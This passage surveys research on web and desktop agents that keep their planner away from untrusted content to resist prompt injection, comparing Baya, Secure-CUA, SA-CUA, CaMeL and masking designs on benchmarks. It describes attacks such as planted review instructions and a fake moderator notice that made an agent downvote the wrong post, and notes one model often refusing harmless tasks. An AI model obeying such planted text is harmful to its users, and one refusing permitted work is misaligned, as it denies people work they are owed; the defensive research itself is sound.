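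Baya uses a website by calling typed functions instead of clicking through its pages. Chow and colleagues first built a set of these functions for each website by hand. They started with the functions that the site already offered to other programs, and corrected and completed the documentation. Where a function was missing, they wrote one that operated the page in a hidden browser. In either case, Baya's planner sees the same "search products" function, which takes a search phrase and returns a list of products with names, prices and ratings.

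Baya's planner can look up functions and test its program against made-up replies before the live run. If the live run fails, the planner receives an error message and can rewrite the program up to three times. For example, one function's documentation says that the quantity is optional, but the live site rejects requests without it. The planner can learn this from the first failure and add a quantity. The error messages are not allowed to contain text from the site's content, such as a product review. Baya therefore uses a branching plan with limited replanning.

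Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ReAct agents on 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. One ReAct agent used only a browser. The other could also use the same functions as Baya, with the same documentation and advice. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Website | Tasks | Baya | ReAct, browser and functions | ReAct, browser only |
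|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 154 | 83% | 75% | 60% |
| Online shop | 171 | 69% | 63% | 58% |
| Shop administration | 150 | 77% | 80% | 56% |
| Forum | 106 | 85% | 42% | 43% |
| All | 581 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |

Baya beat the ReAct agent that had the same functions by 11.1 points, so the penalty is negative. None of the planted instructions in the security tests changed its actions. This appears to be the best result yet for planning without feedback.

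Much of Baya's lead comes from the forum, where it solved twice as many tasks as either ReAct agent. Without the forum, its overall lead shrinks to about 4 points. The functions didn't help the ReAct agent on the forum, which suggests that it used them badly or kept going back to the browser. But in a separate set of 36 forum tests that included attacks, the ReAct agent with functions completed 91.7% of the users' own tasks using Claude, and Baya completed 61.1%.

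Chow and colleagues argue that the comparison isolates the effect of compiling the plan in advance, since both agents had the same functions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because Baya could write code, test it and start again after a failure, while the ReAct agent chose one action at a time and had to finish within 30 steps. A short loop can go through 50 pages of orders, but an agent that requests one page at a time runs out of steps.

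An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in a structured format called JSON, with a fixed set of operations for filtering, repeating and branching. Averaged over all the tasks and models, it solved 59%, about 8 points less than the ReAct agent with the same functions. Writing the plans as code instead was enough to put Baya 11 points ahead. A ReAct agent that could also write and run programs might well have matched or beaten Baya, but Chow and colleagues didn't test one.

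Baya was also slower and more expensive, averaging 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, against 87 seconds and $0.34 for the ReAct agent with functions. The cost per solved task was roughly $0.90 for Baya and $0.52 for the ReAct agent. Someone who needs the same job done repeatedly could reuse the program and avoid most of this cost. These figures exclude the work of building the functions.

### Why clicks are harder to plan

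Piet and colleagues' annotators judged that every WebArena task could be done by a program written in advance if the planner had complete and reliable functions. Baya came fairly close to that with hand-built functions, although its test left out vaguely worded tasks. Choudhary and colleagues' branching plans, which had to be carried out by clicking through WebArena's ordinary pages, solved 13% of tasks.

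The closed-loop results help separate the effect of the interface from the difficulty of the tasks. The browser-only agents in the two studies both scored about 55%. Adding functions raised the ReAct agent's score by 12 points in Chow and colleagues' test, while the score for planning in advance rose by 65 points between the two studies. Some of that 65-point increase must come from Baya's newer models, its chance to test its programs and its retries, so it overstates what the functions contributed. Still, typed functions appear to matter much more to a planner that can't see the page than to one that can.

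One reason is that the planner can get from a function's documentation what it would otherwise have to observe. A plan for searching a shop through its pages depends on whether a banner covers the search box, where the box is and how the results will appear. A product-search function handles these details and returns a list in a known format. The shop's products are still unknown when the planner writes its program, but the program can sort any list or pick the cheapest item.

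Clicking also takes more steps, and each one can fail. An AgentDojo plan makes about five calls, while the half of a desktop plan that runs makes about 20. Fallbacks reduce the damage only if the planner has predicted the failure and the program can recognise it.

Failures are harder to recognise on a screen. A function that receives a bad request usually returns an error code, which one line of code can check. A click on the wrong link opens a normal page, and the program needs a model to judge whether it is the right one. The average desktop plan had about 24 branches that depended on such judgments. By contrast, Chow and colleagues found that only 11 of 627 Baya programs called a model while they ran, because ordinary code could process the functions' replies.

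Typed functions can also make a task harder if they are too basic. On the shopping site, a customer can repeat an earlier purchase by opening their order history and clicking "Reorder". Through the site's functions, Baya has to look up the customer's number, find the order, identify the item, create a new basket, add the item, supply the delivery and payment details, and submit the order. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the ReAct agent that could use both the browser and the functions beat Baya by 7 points on the shop and 11 on its administration pages. A "reorder" function would give Baya's planner the same shortcut, but the planner can't add functions, so someone would have to notice that it was missing.

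## Giving the planner some of the feedback back

The branching plans that solved 13% of WebArena tasks came from a planner that never saw a web page. Filtered feedback and replanning both let a planner see some of the results of its actions without returning to a full closed loop. Only filtered feedback provides much security, because a planner that reads a hostile page to revise its plan can end up writing a hostile plan.

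### Planning one action at a time

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review might include a line telling the agent to paste it into the Title field, and an advertisement on the same page might mislead the agent about where the Description field is. Choudhary and colleagues use this example to explain their system, Secure-CUA, which goes through the following steps:

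1. A browser extension covers every untrusted region of the page with a numbered box. The label on the box gives the kind of content and its approximate length, but none of the text.
2. The planner receives the user's request, the masked page and a record of earlier steps. It writes a short program for the next action only: get the exact text in box 7, then type it into the Description field.
3. Ordinary software checks the program and runs it. An isolated model, which sees only box 7 and the planner's question, returns the review.
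4. The software stores the review and gives the program a reference to it.
5. Another model finds the Description field on the masked page. It sees neither the review nor the advertisement.
6. The software clicks on the field and types the review. It then masks the new page, including the text it has just typed, and the planner writes its next program.

The program can choose what to do based on true-or-false answers, numbers, choices from a fixed list, or whether free text matches phrases the planner wrote beforehand. Apart from this comparison, it can only store free text, type it into a field or return it to the user. It can't use the text to describe what to click on, because the planner has to write that description in advance. A program may ask up to 32 questions, and a later program can reuse a stored answer.

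The planner does learn a little about the hidden content. Its record shows which action the last program took, so if the program clicks on an author's name only when it matches "CameronKelsey", the planner can infer from a click that the name matched. Whoever wrote the hidden text can affect which of the planner's branches runs, but can't add a new one.

The fifth step closes a gap in the whole-task plans of Foerster and colleagues, where the model that locates each click takes the unmasked screen as input. Choudhary and colleagues attacked that design on a forum task in which the agent had to upvote a particular post. They planted a fake moderator's notice with false coordinates for the upvote button. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted someone else's post, even though the program had followed the correct branch and specified the correct button.

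### What Secure-CUA loses

In Choudhary and colleagues' WebArena test, Secure-CUA solved 53.55% of the tasks, only 1.57 percentage points less than the closed loop. The tasks were split equally among a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The average penalty is small, but the results differ widely between models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the closed loop on all four sites, including by 20.4 points on the administration pages and 6.2 points on GitLab. Because the overall average was still slightly negative, Secure-CUA must have scored at least 5.7 points lower than the closed loop on average across Claude and GPT. Its largest single loss was 13.4 points, with Claude.

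Choudhary and colleagues suggest that Gemini gained because dividing the work leaves the planner with less to take in on crowded pages. Better clicking may also have helped, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 located the buttons for Secure-CUA whichever model did the planning, while the ordinary Gemini agent had to find them itself. This may have hidden part of what Gemini lost through filtering, so the 5.7 points for the other two models is probably a better guide to the penalty than the headline figure.

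Filtering increased running time much more than token use. Secure-CUA used about 10% more tokens than the closed loop on average. The increase came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 275,000 tokens per task to 410,000, while Claude's use stayed about the same and Gemini's fell slightly. An average attempt took about 141 seconds with the closed loop, 426 with Secure-CUA and 408 with whole-task plans. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly 4 minutes of running time per solved task for the closed loop, 13 for Secure-CUA and 52 for whole-task plans.

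People also had to write the rules that Secure-CUA uses to mark content as untrusted. The forum required 18 entries, the shop 24, GitLab 66 and the administration pages 123. The rules were strict enough to hide even product names and descriptions on the shop. Still, only about a fifth of the planner's programs queried the isolated model for hidden information. The planner mostly relied on menus, buttons, field labels and the layout of the page.

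This comparison comes from the Secure-CUA paper itself and included no attacks. The case for Secure-CUA's security is an argument that assumes the labels are correct and the clicks are accurate. The whole-task plans came from an older planner, which may explain part of Secure-CUA's 40-point lead over them. But a separate study, described below, used the same planning models for every design and still found that filtered feedback led by 22 to 41 points.

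### How much to let through

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give the planner more feedback in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their system also hides untrusted regions behind labelled boxes, but it returns the isolated model's answers to the planner, which then chooses its next action as an ordinary ReAct agent would. The answers must be simple values, such as a date or a choice from a list of at most ten options. The planner can query each box no more than five times, which stops it from extracting hidden text letter by letter.

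They built ten websites, including a bank, a mailbox and a travel site, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks, such as sorting products by name, could be done without any hidden content. The other half needed some, such as finding how much the user sent to Sarah on Tuesday. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost per task by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent saw less clutter and used the site's filters instead of scrolling.

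On 41 kinds of GitLab task from WebArena, the masked agent solved most of what the ordinary agent could. It gave up on four kinds, all of which needed free text, such as the email address of a project's most active contributor. When Nikolić and colleagues let the isolated model return text that a user had approved, the agent recovered the full success rate. Secure-CUA can handle some of these cases without approval, because it can pass an email address to the user without showing it to the planner. Requests for free text are common, making up nearly half of Secure-CUA's queries.

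Restricting answers to simple values keeps instructions away from the planner, but a simple value can still be false. Suppose the user wants to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The masked agent can't read the project names, so it asks the isolated model whether each project is "dotfiles" and stops at the first yes. If an attacker can get the model to answer yes for a different project, the agent will invite Marko to the wrong one. Secure-CUA has the same weakness because it controls how the program uses an answer but not whether the answer is true.

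Fides, a 2025 design by Manuel Costa and colleagues for agents that call typed tools, also lets the planner adapt as it goes. It hides untrusted tool outputs from the planner and tracks which values came from them. It allows an action with consequences only if the information behind the decision and the relevant details of the action are trustworthy enough.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* adapts Fides's rule to on-screen content and adds a way for hidden values to become trusted. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner can't read the name at first. The system works out which names to expect, using sources the post's author can't influence, such as the user's request, the planner's knowledge or an official list of packages. If the name in the post matches, the planner may read and use it. An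 attacker can make this check fail, but can't use it to pass the planner a name of their choosing.

This system, SA-CUA, lost far more than the other two. The table gives its results on tasks without attacks. The first 36 tasks come from OSWorld, and the other 99 from Nikolić and colleagues' own websites.

| Tasks | Planning model | Closed loop | Filtered feedback | Whole-task plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
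| OSWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 30.6% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.3% | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| Ten websites | Qwen3.8-27B | 90.9% | 50.5% | 9.1% |
| Ten websites | GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.9% | 49.5% | 19.2% |

SA-CUA scored 19 to 42 points below the closed loop, or 33% to 48% of the closed-loop score. On almost the same website tasks, Nikolić and colleagues' masking had barely lowered scores.

One difference is how the systems decide what to hide. Nikolić and colleagues labelled their own sites, while SA-CUA starts with the whole screen covered and reveals only what its automatic rules can identify as trustworthy. In a test on 115 hand-labelled web pages, with GPT-5.6 Luna writing the rules, SA-CUA wrongly hid 56% of the trusted elements, so its planner was missing much of the ordinary interface as well as the risky text. SA-CUA also refuses to click or type in untrusted regions, and some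 tasks depend on claims it can't check. For example, the seller's description may be the only place that mentions a feature someone wants in a laptop. The loss therefore comes from both hidden feedback and blocked actions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

SA-CUA did much better on tasks that didn't depend on the hidden text. On 42 forum and GitLab tasks with planted instructions, such as commenting on an issue, it completed 88.9% with Qwen and 100% with GPT, slightly more than the unprotected agent. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, its successful runs used 7.5 times as many tokens as the closed loop's, or 4.2 times as many after allowing for the discount on repeated text.

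It isn't clear how well automatic labels can work. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify the untrusted parts of Booking, Reddit and GitLab from the structure of the pages, with the text removed. The untrusted groups of elements that it missed made up 0% to 8.5% of all the groups they counted. But when the SA-CUA team applied the same method to its 115 pages, 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text stayed visible. That team used other models, counted individual elements instead of groups, and defined untrusted content more broadly, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Nikolić and colleagues were also testing their own method, while the SA-CUA team was testing a rival's. For now, the small penalties reported for filtered feedback were measured on sites where people wrote the labels.

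### How often to revise the plan

Replanning gives the planner feedback less often, but unfiltered. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) compared fixed and revised plans on 165 web tasks. The planner writes a short list of steps in ordinary language, and a second model turns each step into clicks and typing. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner can at first only write that the second model should open the list of contributors and follow whoever is at the top. Once the list is open, the planner can revise the plan to name that person.

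The system solved 53.9% of the tasks when the plan was revised after every action and 43.6% when the plan was fixed. Keeping later results from the planner therefore lowered the score by 10.3 points, or 19%. When the executor had no special training for web tasks, the scores were 44.2% and 29.6%, a drop of 14.6 points, or 33%. The weaker executor apparently relied more on the planner to interpret what had happened.

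In both versions, the second model read the current page and could adapt a vague step to what it found, so the difference of 10.3 points, which amounts to 17 tasks, doesn't measure how much a fully open-loop agent would lose. The difference also isn't purely the effect of feedback, because the planner that revised its plans had extra training on examples of revision. Still, Erdogan and colleagues report that fixed plans worked well for opening a known page or sorting a table, but badly when the next step depended on search results or a list of past orders, which is consistent with feedback helping the planner.

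Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that revising after every action is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan. AdaPlanner had already shown that an agent can wait for one of its checks to fail before revising its plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) allowed only one revision, after an agent had repeatedly failed to complete a sub-goal. The model could then continue the old plan from the last success or start again.

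On 104 tasks on live websites, that single revision clearly raised the success rate of GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, but did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revised plans were less similar to the plans people had written for the same tasks, but the agent completed more of their steps. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the scores are less reliable than WebArena's automatic checks.

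Even with a correct human-written plan, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and it often repeated an action that had just failed. An agent like this gets plenty of feedback but uses it poorly, which limits how much a better or more frequently revised plan can help.

The robots that imitate people tend to do best with medium-length chunks of movement, so the best interval may be somewhere in the middle. For software agents, it presumably depends on how soon a plan becomes outdated and how much damage the agent can do before anyone notices.

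### Fixed and revised plans on four benchmarks

A larger comparison suggests that revising the plan doesn't always help. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on housework, web tasks and software bugs. One version of their agent had no plan, and another had a plan in its prompt that it could ignore. In the other two, the software took the agent through the plan, either keeping the original or revising what remained after each step. The table gives each version's average success rate across the three models, each of which did every task three times.

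| Benchmark | Tasks | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan, enforced | Revised plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 36.2% | 39.1% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| Mind2Web | 1,341 | 5.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 23.0% | 23.6% | 30.7% | 26.8% |
| WebArena | 204 | 36.8% | 37.1% | 34.2% | 35.6% |

Revising the plan helped all three models on ALFWorld, where a model has to write its first plan without knowing which cabinet holds the soap. Fixed plans scored 7.5 points (12%) lower there on average. On SWE-bench Verified, fixed plans scored 3.9 points higher. The bug report and the code contain most of what the agent needs from the start, so revision may mainly give a weak model more chances to abandon a sound plan. On WebArena, revision raised Gemma's score by 7.4 points and lowered Qwen's by 4.9.

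An executor still has to turn each step of a fixed plan into commands, and it probably sees the environment while doing so. These differences therefore measure the value of changing the plan, and are little evidence of how an agent would perform if it got no results at all.

### Whether a plan helps an agent that sees everything

The same table shows that a closed-loop agent gained very little from a plan in its prompt. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the plan changed success by between −2.4 and +4.4 points, with an average gain of 0.7. Shahnovsky and Dror had also found no benefit from this sort of plan on WebArena.

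One reason is that the agents often didn't follow their plans. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, they carried out all the steps in order in only 12% to 45% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because it takes judgment to decide whether an action counts as a given step. Two people who checked 100 of the attempts agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

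Plans were more useful when the software made the agent follow them. Even with a fixed plan, agents did better than with no plan on three of the four benchmarks. However, much of the gain on ALFWorld came from Gemma, which solved 11% of the games without a plan and 52% with a fixed one. A model that is poor at running its own loop may simply benefit from having ordinary software run the loop.

Oota and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek. The version that scored 92% writes several plans, carries out each one separately and has a model pick the best result, so it gets several attempts at the task. Another version, which breaks the task into sub-goals, reached 96% when given up to three retries. The comparison is good evidence that extra attempts help, but only weak evidence that following a plan does.

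A bad plan can also be worse than no plan. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, a trained web agent solved 37.0% of the tasks without a plan. Adding plans from a model with no training on those websites reduced this to 23.6%, while a well-trained planner raised it to 43.6%.

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found bigger benefits with typed tools. They also recorded whether the agent made any invalid calls, such as trying to delete a contact whose identifier it hadn't looked up. They used 200 tasks from BFCL, which involves sequences of function calls, and 200 from ToolSandbox, in which calls change a simulated environment. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

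| Agent | BFCL, tasks solved | BFCL, no invalid calls | ToolSandbox, tasks solved | ToolSandbox, no invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| ReAct with an optional plan | 78% | 78% | 61% | 82% |
| ReAct guided by a plan | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
| ReAct guided by a checked plan | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

On BFCL, the plan and the feedback both contributed a great deal. Guiding the agent with a plan raised success by 33 points, but more than half of the runs with a plan included an invalid call. The agent recovered in 88% of those runs, so about half of its successes came after an error. If the software had stopped at the first invalid call, as it would with a blind plan, at most 47% of these planned runs could have succeeded. Without a plan, the agent never recovered from an invalid call.

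In the last version, a second model checked the plan before the agent made any calls. It looked for missing tools, badly formed inputs, steps whose conditions weren't met and values that no earlier step would supply, and sent the plan back for correction if it found any. This doubled the share of BFCL runs without an invalid call, from 47% to 94%, while the success rate stayed the same. This is promising for separated designs because the checker worked from the user's goal, the tool descriptions and a short summary of the current state. As long as that summary contains no untrusted text, a planner could get this feedback without risking prompt injection.

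The benefit didn't carry over to customer service. Rezaeian and colleagues ran the same agents on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, in which a simulated customer replies to the agent as it works. GPT-5.4 made the fewest invalid calls with plain ReAct, but solved the most tasks, 51%, when guided by an unchecked plan. With Llama 4 Maverick, the agent guided by an unchecked plan did no better than plain ReAct, at 18%. In a separate test, having GPT-5.4 check its plan up to five times added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task without measurably reducing invalid calls. Rezaeian and colleagues suspect the plans went out of date as the customer answered questions and the bookings changed, though they didn't test this.

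## Whether better models or better interfaces shrink the penalty

A stronger model should write better plans, but it should also make better use of feedback. The penalty therefore shrinks only if the open-loop score rises by more points than the closed-loop score. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks in a closed loop and 30% with plans written in advance. If its successor scores 80% and 60%, the penalty falls from 30 points to 20, but if it scores 90% and 40%, the penalty rises to 50.

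Foerster and colleagues expect the gap to close, predicting that plans written in advance will become more useful "as reasoning models improve". A planner that anticipates more cookie banners, error messages and oddly placed menus can write a branch for each.

The gap may instead persist or grow, because developers now train models to think about each tool result before making the next call. That training should make models better at recovering from surprises, a skill that a planner can't use if it never sees the results. Some of the penalty also comes from facts that no planner could foresee, such as which email has the plumber's invoice attached. On any one benchmark, though, the gap can't grow indefinitely, because once the closed-loop agent solves nearly everything, only the open-loop agent has room to improve.

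### Five models with and without CaMeL

The fairest way to test these predictions is to run several models on the same tasks, each with and without the separated design. Peters-Gill and colleagues did this when they gave every agent in a team its own CaMeL planner. The model being tested both planned and read the untrusted text. On the industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 lost 13.4 points on average. The average loss across all five models was 21.6 points, so the other three, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, must have lost about 27 on average, or twice as much.

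They found a similar pattern on a second benchmark, which they made by dividing AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks among teams of agents. One agent might handle email, for example, while others handled the calendar and files. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 again lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The penalty didn't always shrink as models became more capable. One reason is that a weak model's low starting score limits how far it can fall. Flash Lite solved only 27.8% of the AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL, so its penalty couldn't exceed 27.8 points. Fable 5's results on this benchmark are also hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the setting with attacks.

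Earlier comparisons are less consistent. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the open-loop agent trailed AdaPlanner by less with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which fits the prediction that the gap will close. But when Ludwig and colleagues stopped coding agents from running code, the weakest model's performance fell the least, perhaps because of its special training. Secure-CUA's filtered feedback helped one frontier model and, on average, hurt the other two.

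Better models may also weaken the reason to accept any penalty. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn against reading this as immunity, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a larger test.

### Nine planners on 17 desktop tasks

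Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners in their desktop design, using UI-TARS to read the screen each time. The table shows how many of the 17 tasks each planner solved.

| Planner | First attempt | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok-4 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 5 |
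| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |

The three lowest-scoring models, all open-weight, solved at most two tasks on the first attempt, while the others solved three to five. Foerster and colleagues report that the weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens and lacked good strategies for complicated programs. This is some evidence that better models write better plans.

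The evidence is thin because each task counts for 6 percentage points. GPT-5's 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to 87%, and GPT-5.1's six with a rate from 17% to 59%. GPT-5.1 is newer, yet it solved half as many tasks. GPT-5's lead came entirely from the eight Chrome tasks, where it solved seven and no other planner solved more than four. Outside Chrome, Grok-4 did slightly better. GPT-5 was also the planner in the main experiments, so the planning instructions may have suited it best.

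The 17 tasks were also easier than the benchmark as a whole, because UI-TARS had already solved them in a closed loop. Nobody ran the nine planners as closed-loop agents on the same tasks, so the comparison shows how well each model planned without feedback, but not how much feedback would have helped it.

In the main experiments, the branching plans scored 17 points below Claude and only 3 below UI-TARS. Both gaps are measured from the same GPT-5 plans, so the gap is larger for Claude because Claude scored higher than UI-TARS as a closed-loop agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether separation hurts strong agents more than weak ones, since that would require the planner to improve as well.

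Extra attempts helped more than most changes of planner. With Claude reading the screen, the success rate rose to about 73% when the system could try 20 different plans. If models become cheap enough, a developer could generate many plans at once, but would still need a way to pick the one that works.

### Training a model to plan

How well a model does when it first tries a new way of planning can be a poor guide to how well it will do after training. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on the ALFWorld chores with ordinary ReAct and with a method called Plan-Execute. In Plan-Execute, the model also had to name its current sub-goal on every turn and decide whether to keep it or switch to a new one. To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, for example, it might first set the sub-goal of finding a cup and keep that sub-goal for several actions.

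They then trained the model with several reinforcement learning methods. PPO is standard, GRPO compares groups of attempts at the same task, and GiGPO also compares individual steps. HiPER, their own method, gives separate credit for choosing a sub-goal, for deciding when to switch, and for the actions taken to reach it. All scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | ReAct | Plan-Execute |
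|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

Before training, asking the model for a plan cut its score by almost two-thirds, perhaps because such a small model had trouble following the longer instructions. After training, planning helped with two of the three existing methods and made no clear difference with the third, GRPO. The HiPER agent switched sub-goals increasingly often early in training, then began keeping each one for several steps.

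This agent saw every observation and could change its sub-goal on any turn, so the results are about how an agent organises its planning, not what it loses without feedback. Still, they suggest caution about the penalties measured so far, because Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues used general-purpose models as planners, with no special training in writing complete programs for tasks the models couldn't see. Such training might raise open-loop scores considerably. Foerster and colleagues suggest it, but they relied on better instructions instead.

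### Training a model to think between tool calls

Developers have put more effort into training models for closed loops. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, built its M2 model around "interleaved thinking", in which the model reasons before each tool call and keeps its earlier reasoning in view. Many users were accidentally discarding that reasoning because a widely used programming interface had no way to send it back to the model, so MiniMax published scores with and without it. Discarding the earlier reasoning lowered M2's score from 87 to 64 on τ²-bench, a customer-service test, and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Scores fell by 6 to 8 points on two other tests of research and tool use, but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

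*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) contrasts this approach with "front-loaded" reasoning, in which a model does all its thinking before it acts and can't adapt to what it finds. Front-loaded reasoning is close to an open loop, but the paper's ablation doesn't test it, because the model still saw every tool result and could reason before each call. It lost only its notes from previous turns. In *DeepTool* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train reasoning between tool calls, keeping those notes likewise improved results on all seven benchmarks.

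Other experiments turned the reasoning off altogether. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 controlled a simulated smart home, and without reasoning its success on simple tasks fell by 2 to 26 points, depending on the kind of task. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed a scratchpad from an agent that solves visual puzzles. The share solved within two attempts fell from 57.5% to 51.75%, while the cost fell by 32%. Even without the scratchpad, the agent solved far more than the 30% solved by a single call to a model that reasoned step by step. The agent could run code to check its answers, but it also divided the work among specialised roles, so its advantage can't all be attributed to feedback.

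In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) separately deleted reasoning and tool output from the histories of two coding agents, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the agents worked on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the software deleted tool output immediately, the model never saw it, but a two-turn delay let the model use each result briefly.

| Deleted from the history | Mini-SWE-agent, tasks solved | Trae agent, tasks solved |
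|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning, immediately | 75 | 77 |
| All tool output, after two turns | 69 | 70 |
| All tool output, immediately | 14 | 0 |

Neither agent did measurably worse after losing all its past reasoning, though Mini-SWE-agent took about twice as many turns. Both did far worse after losing all tool output. Mini-SWE-agent still solved 14 tasks without seeing the contents of any file, possibly because the bug reports gave enough detail or the model remembered the fixes. The Trae agent mostly repeated itself until it ran out of turns.

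These losses are much larger than the 1 to 14 points that coding agents lost when they could read files but not run code. They also overstate the penalty for a properly designed open loop, because the software still prompted these agents for one action at a time, as if they could see the results, and never for a complete plan. But the experiment shows how heavily a capable current model relies on observations when it works in the usual way. Agents also needed most results only briefly, and when they needed an old one again, they often fetched it a second time.

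These results conflict with MiniMax's less than they seem to, since MiniMax also found little effect on SWE-bench Verified. A coding agent can recover much of what it knew by rereading the files, whereas an agent dealing with a customer may have no such record of its own conclusions. But the value of old reasoning varies even outside coding. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), an agent's average score on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks rose from 0.627 to 0.718 when the software deleted all its past thinking.

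None of these experiments compares reasoning between tool calls with the same amount of reasoning before the first call. They show that developers are getting better at training closed-loop agents, but not that these agents' lead over planners without feedback is growing. The comparison of five models is more direct. It gives at most moderate support to the prediction that better planners will narrow the gap, and only for typed tools. Nobody has run a similar comparison on desktop tasks, where the measured losses are largest.

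### Typed actions for the web

Changing the interface can help a planner even if the model stays the same. In *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) propose that websites offer agents "web verbs", which are typed functions for things people do on the site, such as searching for a product or changing an address. Each verb's description covers its inputs, its outputs and how it behaves. It can also include what must be true beforehand, such as the user being signed in, and what will be true afterwards.

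Their example verb for Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. A script fills in the two boxes, clicks "Driving" and reads the result off the page, so a planner can use the verb without knowing where the boxes are or which mode of travel the site shows first. Shahnovsky and Dror's planning agent failed on that last detail when it needed a walking time. A verb with a "mode of travel" setting would have made the choice explicit.

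A verb can also handle pop-ups, expired sessions and small layout changes, which would otherwise need branches in the plan. When it can't handle something, it returns an error, and Jiang and colleagues would then let the agent replan or go back to clicking. Their goal is to make agents reliable and cheap, not to argue for open loops, but the same descriptions would give an open-loop planner much of what it lacks.

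They argue that stronger models will still need this. Even a model that clicks accurately has to keep track of a long series of pages, and small errors build up along the way. In one of their examples, a user wants to visit six museums in Anchorage and rank hotels by their total distance from all six. A program using verbs looked up the distance from each hotel to each museum and added them up. A browser agent put the museums into Google Maps as stops on a single route and used the length of that route, which isn't the total the user wanted.

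Every click worked, so this was a mistake in reasoning. The program may have done better because, as a program, it looped explicitly over hotels and museums, and not because the site offered verbs. The comparison between Baya and ReAct has the same uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues also report that their prototype, which covers more than ten websites, completed every complex task they tried, more than 100 in total. That shows the approach can work, but they give no score for a browser agent on the same tasks.

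The measured gains elsewhere are mixed. *webMCP* (2025) added structured descriptions to web pages to help models interact with them, which cut token use by 67.6% on average, while response quality fell from 98.8% to 97.9%. With scores already that high, better descriptions could save money but could hardly improve accuracy. The strongest evidence for typed functions is still the jump on WebArena from 13% with branching plans made of clicks to 78% with Baya, although newer models and retries account for some of it. That jump is far bigger than any difference between models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. On the web, better interfaces therefore currently look more promising than better models for shrinking the penalty, and they would reduce the number of branches a planner needs even if the planner itself didn't improve.

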